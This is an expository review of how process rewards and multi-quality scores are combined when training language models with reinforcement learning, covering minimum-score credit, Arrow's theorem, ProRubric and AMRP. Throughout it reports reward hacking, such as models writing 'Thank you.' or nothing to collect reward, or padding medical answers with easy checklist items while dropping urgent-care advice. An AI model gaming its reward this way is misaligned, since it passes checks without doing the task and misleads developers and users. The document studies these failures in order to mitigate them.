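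The rise to 0.740 doesn't show how much the minimum contributed, because the version that rewarded agreement used no step scores. Fan and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean on only one of the four sets. With the minimum, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points and the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. With the mean, the reward came close to its maximum of 1, but accuracy ended 0.9 points lower than it started. This is reward hacking. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that easy steps dilute a bad one, as the six extra steps in trace A do. They didn't test the geometric mean, which adding easy steps can also raise.

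In reinforcement learning, rewards for steps usually add up instead of averaging out. The credit for a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, sometimes with less weight on later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with a minimum in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero:

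| Step of trace A | Score | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Adding the six extra steps raises the first step's summed credit from 3.25 to 8.95 but leaves its minimum credit at 0.40. PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, which gives low scores much more weight than high ones.

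Cheng and colleagues compare the sum with the approximate minimum on a real nine-step response. The first three steps only planned the solution. The other six attempted it but contained errors, and the reward model gave those errors negative scores. Under the sum, the planning steps had credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solution step had a negative credit. A model trained on these credits would therefore learn to plan without solving anything. Under the approximate minimum, all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

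On competition maths, training collapsed after 25 updates when the step scores were summed. By update 80, the model's average score on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum step score, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%. Training on correct answers alone gave 48.3%, but took about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

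Using the minimum step score only delayed reward hacking. At about the 270th update, correct answers became much rarer while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write text such as "Thank you." or nothing at all, which the reward model scored highly because it could not detect that no solution would follow. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used the same method with other reward models and also found reward hacking, sometimes so early that the trained models could not be evaluated.

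A trace's minimum score can be raised by leaving out its weakest step as well as by improving it, although Fan and colleagues say that only improving it works. Without its third step, trace A has a minimum of 0.95. Rewarding each step can also lead a model to change how it divides its text. In one version of PURE, a flaw in the baseline penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single enormous step.

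Checking some of the final answers helps with this. When Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and the average score rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the five tests, so the greater stability is the more convincing benefit.

### Misjudged steps and corrected mistakes

The minimum also makes a trace's score depend on its lowest-scoring step, which may be a good step that the reward model scored too low. Suppose that a reward model wrongly gives a low score to 2% of good steps, independently of one another. A sound ten-step trace then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such step, and a sound fifty-step trace has a 64% chance. The minimum would therefore favour short traces for a reason unrelated to their quality.

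Lee and colleagues prove a more general result about the logarithm of a trace's score. Under certain assumptions about the errors in the step scores, the expected squared error of this logarithm grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For a reward model that scores the whole trace at once, the error has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the trace's length.

Their experiments partly support this. Among reward models that output only a number, those that score each step did better on maths than those that score the whole trace, but about as well across 14 subjects that included law and health. Among models that write out a check before giving a verdict, those that judge the whole trace did slightly better on maths and clearly better across the 14 subjects, where they had the best results overall. Models that score each step also lost more accuracy than whole-trace models as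 traces got longer. But an LLM labelled the steps for the 14 subjects, and errors in those labels probably explain some of the difference.

A reward model can also score every step correctly and still give a misleading minimum if the trace corrects an earlier mistake. Suppose Maya's solution first gives her change as £12.30, then corrects it to £11.30. The wrong subtraction keeps its low score, so the minimum is as low as if the error had never been corrected. Yang and colleagues label the correcting step as correct, which helps the last-step rule but doesn't raise the minimum.

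Lee and colleagues tested process reward models on traces from ProcessBench that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. The models did particularly badly at recognising that the answers were right, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues used what appear to be the same 521 traces for the opposite purpose, to test whether reward models could find the wrong step. They counted it as a failure if a model overlooked that step because the answer was right.

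So a low score for one of these traces counts as a mistake in one paper and a success in the other. Both readings can be reasonable, because a right answer doesn't show that the model corrected its error. The model may have made a second error that cancelled the first, or the wrong step may not have affected the result. To decide between them, someone would have to check what happened after each wrong step.

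Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, propose a rule that allows for repairs. Their reward model estimates two probabilities for each step t: aₜ, the chance that the step breaks a sound solution, and bₜ, the chance that it repairs a flawed one. The probability gₜ that the solution contains no unresolved error after step t is

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − aₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)bₜ,

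starting from g₀ = 1. If no step can repair anything, every b is zero and the rule reduces to the product of the values 1 − aₜ. For trace A, chances of breaking the solution of 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05 give the same 0.34 as before. If the fourth step also has a 90% chance of repairing an earlier error, the result is 0.361 × 0.95 + 0.639 × 0.90, or about 0.92. A wrong step that nobody repairs still lowers the score, and adding harmless steps can't hide it.

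Gan and colleagues report average improvements over Qwen's process reward model of 5.6% when the scores guide a search for solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. The two reward models also differ in their base models and training data, so the new rule may not explain all of the gain. Gan and colleagues take their step labels from PRM800K, where labellers nearly always stopped at the first mistake, so their reward model has to learn what a repair looks like almost entirely from whether solutions end in the right answer. It could mistake a lucky answer for a repair, although they try to limit this by using an LLM judge to filter the solutions.

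## How should scores for different qualities be combined?

After a developer combines the step scores, an explanation may still have separate scores for truth, clarity and relevance. Developers usually combine these into one number with a weighted sum, as Gaebler and colleagues did for their 89 items. The weights fix how much a gain in one quality offsets a loss in another. If truth has a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, losing a point of truth always lowers the total as much as losing two points of clarity, whether the explanation is nearly perfect or mostly false. The actual trade-off can differ from the one set by the weights if the scores overlap, as in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, where three of the four equally weighted aspects measured nearly the same thing.

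Some explanations can't win at any exchange rate. Suppose that truth and clarity each run from 0 to 1:

| Explanation | Truth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If truth has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the totals are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.45 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never comes first. Yet neither A nor B beats C on both qualities, and a reader might well prefer C to an explanation that is unreadable or completely false. C loses because tossing a coin between A and B would give an average of 0.5 on each quality, and an explanation that scores below that average on both qualities can't have the highest weighted sum. But a reader sees only one explanation and so never gets that average.

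### What rankings alone can't settle

A developer might try to avoid exchange rates by using only the order in which each aspect ranks the explanations. Majority voting is one such rule, with the aspects as voters. It can fail with just three explanations:

| Aspect | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | D | E | F |
| Clarity | E | F | D |
| Relevance | F | D | E |

D beats E on truth and relevance, E beats F on truth and clarity, and F beats D on clarity and relevance. Whichever explanation the developer picks, another beats it on two of the three aspects.

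The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He set out conditions for a rule that turns several rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes them for voters, but they carry over to aspects:

| Condition | Applied to explanations |
|---|---|
| Social ordering | The result ranks the explanations without any cycles. |
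| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any rankings that the aspects might give. |
| Weak Pareto | If every aspect ranks D above E, so does the result. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single aspect settles every comparison. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether D ranks above E depends only on how the aspects rank those two. |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no rule meets all these conditions except in the simplest cases. A choice between two explanations is one such case, because majority voting can't produce a cycle there.

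In *Theory choice and social choice*, Okasha (2011) applied Arrow's theorem to choosing between scientific theories. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had observed that scientists judge theories by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. He thought that scientists could weigh these criteria differently and still be equally rational (Boyer Kassem, 2026, *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*). Okasha's result is more worrying because, if criteria are like voters and Arrow's conditions apply, scientists have no acceptable rule for combining the criteria.

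Following the economist Amartya Sen, Okasha suggests giving the rule more information than rankings. If scores show how much better one theory is than another, and a point means the same on every criterion, a scientist can add them up. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* offers a similar solution, in which scientists use the same set of verbal grades for every criterion. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees that missing information causes the problem, but denies that the information is missing from the rule's inputs.

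A weighted sum of scores therefore escapes Arrow's theorem, but only if the scales are comparable. Suppose one explanation gets 5 for truth and 2 for clarity, and another gets 3 and 5. With equal weights, the second wins by 8 to 7. If a different judge used a wider scale for truth and gave 9 and 4 instead of 5 and 3, the first would win by 11 to 9, though the ranking on each quality would be the same. Developers can't assume that scales are comparable, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that one judge's scores needed very different corrections for different traits.

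In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) questions whether a rule for choosing theories needs to handle every possible set of rankings. Voters can change their minds, but a criterion such as simplicity can rank the same theories in only a few ways. Morreau uses a simple model of science to argue that Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't apply. But some variants of the theorem require only that the possible rankings be varied enough, and Morreau finds that these variants do limit the choice of rule. Okasha later replied to Morreau and another critic, Jacob Stegenga.

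The restriction probably helps less with explanations than with a few rival theories. A consistent judge would always rank the same two explanations the same way, but a training run produces many thousands of new explanations. Their scores are likely to include most of the possible patterns, so a developer can't count on avoiding the awkward patterns.

### Higher scores, worse medical answers

In training, how much each quality counts relative to the others also affects what a model learns to write. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested this on medical advice. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using checklists that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. An LLM judge decided whether each answer met each criterion. The reward was the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer met, divided by the highest possible total.

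They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors wrote and that were kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly says that the user needs emergency care. With the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that question.

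Adding up scores gives a model as much credit for meeting an easy criterion as for an equally weighted hard one. Deciding whether a patient needs urgent care takes medical reasoning, while reminding them to drink water takes almost none. A model can therefore lose points on the important decision about urgent care and make them up with easy advice.

Before training the model, the researchers checked this by editing its answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the roughly one-point change from rewording an answer. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice and still score higher if it also named another item from the checklist.

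Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns on average 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 times what it would earn in a sum. If the model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, meeting the third earns on average 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 times what it would earn in a sum. The reward therefore encourages the model to finish a nearly complete group instead of meeting easy criteria in groups it will fail anyway.

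The table shows results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
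| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Neither tripling the weight of critical criteria nor making the answers 42% shorter helped. Together, these results are good evidence that the rule for combining the criteria caused much of the loss. The sum also didn't give the best coverage, although it rewards coverage most directly.

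The evidence for all-or-nothing groups in particular is weaker. Partial credit worked just as well, and so did having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. A developer could therefore avoid much of the damage by giving the judge the detailed criteria but asking for a single score, though this would lose some of the information that separate scores provide.

ProRubric also left appropriateness well below that of the untrained model. It still adds the groups' scores together, so extra material can raise the total, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Imitating example answers from the dataset that supplied the checklists raised appropriateness to 66.3, much higher than ProRubric did, but lowered accuracy on medical and science exams.

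DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged appropriateness. Its agreement with doctors' judgements was 0.62 on a scale where the average doctor scored 0.65, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for doctors. The effect of a weighted sum also depended on the task. It lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in a separate test on medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

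### Tidy answers that are wrong

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics with only three rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, awarding up to one point each for a correct answer, the required format and suitable length. Between the 35th and 40th updates, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together gained about 0.70 points, which more than offset the 0.17 lost on accuracy.

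If an answer gets one point each for being correct, neatly formatted and short, a wrong answer that is neat and short gets two points, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted gets one. A developer may reasonably want all three qualities, but adding the scores ranks the wrong answer above the correct one. Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking.

They describe two stages. First, the sum gives the same total to different kinds of answer, so training can't distinguish a correct but untidy answer from a wrong one that meets only the format requirement. The model then learns format and length before accuracy because they are easier. Once most of its answers are short and wrong, it has few correct ones to learn from. The algorithm compares a group of eight answers to each problem. If every problem were equally hard, a group would contain no correct answer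 9% of the time at the earlier accuracy and 47% at the later one. In those groups, the accuracy reward can't push the model towards correct answers.

During training, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while the format score rose from 25.6% to 94.4%.

### Rules that limit compensation

Other rules treat a low score differently. Suppose that a developer has these three explanations:

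| Explanation | Truth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| K | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| L | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Different rules favour different explanations:

| Rule | J | K | L | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Enough clarity can make up for any loss of truth. |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | Clarity is worth less when truth is low, and the reverse. |
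| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | An explanation is only as good as its worst quality. |
| Pass mark of 0.55 on both | fail | fail | pass | Falling short on one quality is enough to fail. |
| Truth first, clarity only for ties | first | third | second | No gain in clarity is worth any loss of truth. |

No choice of weights would put L first either, but it wins under the lowest-score rule and is the only explanation to pass on both qualities. A pass mark gives little guidance for training when every explanation fails or every one passes. When the ProRubric study merged all the criteria into one group, all the answers to a question got the same reward in about two thirds of cases.

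The lowest-score rule can be too strict. It prefers scores of 0.45 and 0.45 to scores of 1 and 0.44, although the difference of 0.01 could easily be a judge's error. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, use a softer version for reasoning about images. If v₁ to vₖ are the scores and z₁ to zₖ are target scores, the combined score is

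g = −max(zⱼ − vⱼ) − 0.1 × Σ(zⱼ − vⱼ).

The first part depends on the quality furthest from its target, and the second gives some credit for the rest. With targets of 1, an explanation scoring 0.45 on both qualities gets −0.66, and one scoring 1 and 0.44 gets about −0.62, so the second now ranks higher. An explanation scoring 1 and 0 gets −1.10, so it still ranks below the balanced one.

Lv and colleagues used this worst-quality rule to search for good reasoning traces, then trained a model to prefer them. The full method reached 79.7% accuracy on a validation set, compared with 75.3% for a version that searched with a weighted sum. But worst-quality search without the final preference training reached only 73.6%, and they don't make clear which training the weighted-sum version received. Better evidence for the rule comes from a comparison with equal scoring and search effort, where it found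 traces whose lowest scores were higher.

Their method still lets some high scores make up for low ones. For a whole trace, they average each quality over the steps before finding the worst quality, so good steps can hide a bad one. They then average the result with a score for whether the answer is correct, so a correct answer can make up for poor reasoning.

### Putting correctness first

A strict priority order ranks explanations by truth and uses clarity only to break ties. In Arrow's terms, this makes truth a dictator, which may be what a developer wants. But scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so a difference of 0.001 in truth would outweigh any difference in clarity. A workable priority order needs some way to decide when a score is good enough.

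*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) ranks qualities by importance and uses teacher models instead of a combined reward. The method first trains specialist teachers, for example one for correct reasoning and one for short answers. A student model then writes several solutions to each problem. If a solution's answer is wrong, the student learns from the specialist for correctness. If it is right, the method checks reasoning quality, and only then length. For scores without a clear maximum, a solution needs improvement on that quality if it scores below its group's average. The method also removes the parts of a specialist's feedback that conflict with feedback from specialists for more important qualities.

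They compared this with several other methods on problems from three mathematics competitions. The table gives the share of the conciseness specialist's gain that each method achieved:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gain in conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.711 | 0% |
| Separately normalised rewards, equal weights | 0.559 | 356% |
| Separately normalised rewards, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | 0.700 | 91% |
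| Other rewards count only if the answer is correct | about 0.734 | 49% |
| Priority order with specialist teachers | 0.745 | 47% |

With equal weights, the model shortened its average solution from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and got far more answers wrong. A much larger weight on correctness prevented most of this. The priority order was the most accurate, but making the other rewards depend on a correct answer came within about one percentage point and is much simpler. Most methods were trained only once, so that difference is uncertain.

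Prioritizing some qualities can also limit improvement in less important ones. When Jang and colleagues used five qualities and four specialists, accuracy and correct reasoning improved, but scores for checking the work and for efficiency fell slightly below those of the untrained model.

Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, instead multiply the reward for reasoning by a small number when the answer is wrong. If F is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model's steps match reference steps, the reward is

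0.65 + 0.35F for a correct answer, and 0.35F × 0.3 for a wrong one.

With F at 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.86 and a wrong one earns 0.063. Barrios and Jin trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about images:

| Reward | Accuracy | Match with reference steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.9% | 0.480 |
| Correct answer only | 44.3% | 0.429 |
| Answer and steps added together | 44.9% | 0.426 |
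| Steps multiplied down for wrong answers | 41.4% | 0.633 |
| The same, after first training on answers and format | 47.5% | 0.633 |

Multiplication may not have caused the large difference in step matching. Barrios and Jin argue that a sum lets a model guess the answer and ignore the steps, but their own formula still gives a reward of 0.65 to a correct guess with no matching steps. The formula uses an ordinary weighted sum for correct answers, so multiplication changes only the reward for wrong ones. The two versions that used multiplication also had a procedure for removing conflicts between the updates for answers and steps, and the run with added rewards became unstable. Matching reference steps is an imperfect measure of reasoning, because a valid solution may take a different route.

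### Rescaling the scores and adjusting the weights

A developer who keeps a weighted sum can still rescale each reward separately before adding them, as *GDPO* (2026) does. Many training algorithms instead add the rewards first, then compare each total with the group's average and spread to get Ψ. This can hide how much better one attempt is than another. If two attempts get totals of 0 and 1, their values of Ψ are −1 and +1. If the better attempt succeeds on two qualities, so that the totals are 0 and 2, the values are still −1 and +1.

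GDPO makes the same calculation for each reward separately and then adds the results, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Succeeding on one quality now gives +1, and succeeding on two gives +2. A final rescaling across many questions keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards.

This keeps more information, but it also makes the relative weight of each quality depend on the other responses. Suppose one of four responses is accurate but unclear, two are clear but inaccurate, and the fourth is neither clear nor accurate. GDPO gives 0.73 to the accurate response and 0.42 to each clear one. If one of the clear responses were instead accurate but unclear, the accurate responses would each get 0.42 and the remaining clear one 0.73. A pass-or-fail quality counts for more when the group is unevenly split on it. The comparison between two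 responses therefore depends on the others in the group, which Arrow's independence condition rules out.

GDPO, which rescales each reward separately, helped in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Average accuracy was 52.5% with it and 37.5% when they added the rewards before rescaling them, though the untrained model scored higher than both, at 55.9%. Jang and colleagues' results show that separate rescaling doesn't protect accuracy if the weights are poor. GDPO solves a problem with the size of the rewards but doesn't determine which quality matters most.

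Yuan and colleagues' own remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It gives a reward more weight if it is lower than the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or has stopped improving. AMRP multiplies together one number for each of these signs, then scales the results so that the average weight is 1. Suppose that accuracy averages 0.10, format and length each average 0.95, all three are pass-or-fail, and none is changing. With the default settings, accuracy would get a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.07 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length would then earn 2.87, while a wrong answer that passes on both would earn 0.13.

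With AMRP, average accuracy rose to 60.7%, but the format score fell to 70.2%. Adding AMRP to GDPO also raised accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2%. In a test of question answering with citations, a Llama model's average score for correctness and citation quality rose from 59.2 to 75.6. For general chatbot answers, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose together, the score rose only from 81.0 to 81.6. The combining rule seems to matter less when the qualities don't conflict.

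AMRP assumes that the rewards are on comparable scales and that a low score means the model needs to improve. But a quality can score low because the judge is harsh or the task is hard, and AMRP would still increase its weight. In their comparison with fixed weights, Yuan and colleagues tried only one unequal set, with 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Under these weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length ties with a wrong answer that succeeds on both. Average accuracy with this set was 45.9%, and much more weight on accuracy might have narrowed the gap to AMRP.

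### Letting a judge or the data set the weights

In *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an LLM judge chooses how much weight to give each aspect of a question's answers before it sees them. The judge then scores two answers on each aspect, and a calculator computes the weighted sums. This assumes that the judge knows which aspects matter for the question. The models tested gave more weight to accuracy and less to creativity for a maths problem than for a writing task.

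GPT-4's agreement with people on which answer was better changed as follows:

| Test set | One overall score per answer | GPT-4 combines its aspect scores | Calculator combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately misleading answers | 70.8% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| Summaries | 38.0% | 51.0% | 53.0% |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 67.8% | 66.8% | 65.3% |
| Chatbot answers (FairEval) | 46.3% | 48.8% | 51.3% |

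The calculator usually helped, and most results for the three other models were similar. But the comparison doesn't show whether the judge's weights were any good, because it has no version with equal weights. On two of the four test sets, the models' rankings of which qualities matter most differed more from people's rankings than people's rankings differed from each other. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at combining scores without a calculator.

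Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, take the weights from the scores themselves. They rated chatbot responses on ten safety rules and measured how evenly the scores for each rule were spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p,

where each p is the share of responses that got a particular score. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. On one dataset, the correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy at picking the response that people preferred was −0.96. ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2). A rule whose scores are spread evenly over five levels would get roughly half the weight of one that gives the same score 90% of the time and one other score the rest of the time.

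On a safety benchmark, a reward model with these weights chose the better response 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

The method treats widely spread scores as a sign of unreliable judgement, but this may not hold for other qualities. If a set of explanations ranges evenly from terrible to excellent, a perfect judge would spread its scores evenly too. Li, Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that high-entropy rules should get little weight, but it assumes that such rules don't score better responses higher than worse ones, which doesn't follow from evenly spread scores. AMRP instead gives more weight to rewards that vary a lot, because it treats variation as a sign that the model still has something to learn.

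### Keeping the scores separate

A developer who only has to choose an explanation can put off choosing weights by keeping every unbeaten, or Pareto efficient, explanation and discarding the rest. A, B and C are all unbeaten, so the developer keeps C, although no weighted sum would choose it.

This works best with few aspects. Among eight explanations with unrelated scores and no ties, an average of 2.7 would be unbeaten when two aspects are scored and 6.7 when five are. Fewer would be unbeaten if the aspects were correlated. Noise also keeps poor explanations in the set, since a single score that is high by chance can be enough to keep one there. A related problem occurred in Schuff and colleagues' Pareto ranking, where a system that gave random answers shared first place.

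A person can then choose from the explanations that remain. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that a more nuanced view of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion about scientific theories. A developer could, for example, drop the demand that a rule rank every pair of explanations. A doctor and a patient may reasonably choose different explanations of the same diagnosis, and a single ranking would hide that difference.

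However, the person still has to make the trade-off and may make it badly. In Hosking and colleagues' study, factual errors lowered raters' overall scores much less than refusals did. Showing the scores next to each explanation might help people notice a low score for truth, but they could still give it too little weight.

Training needs far more decisions than people can make one at a time. Some methods learn from pairs of responses, so a developer could use only pairs in which one explanation is at least as good as the other on every aspect. With two unrelated aspects, about half of all pairs would qualify, but with five, only about one in sixteen would. Such training would also not teach the model how to handle conflicts between qualities.

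People could instead choose between finished models. Rewarded Soups, one of the methods Jang and colleagues tested, trains a separate model for each reward and then averages the models' parameters. Mixing a reasoning specialist and a conciseness specialist equally kept 61% of the gain in accuracy and 67% of the gain in conciseness. Giving the reasoning specialist twice the weight kept 73% of the accuracy gain and 44% of the conciseness gain. A developer could make several mixtures without further training and let users compare their explanations before deciding how to weight the two qualities.
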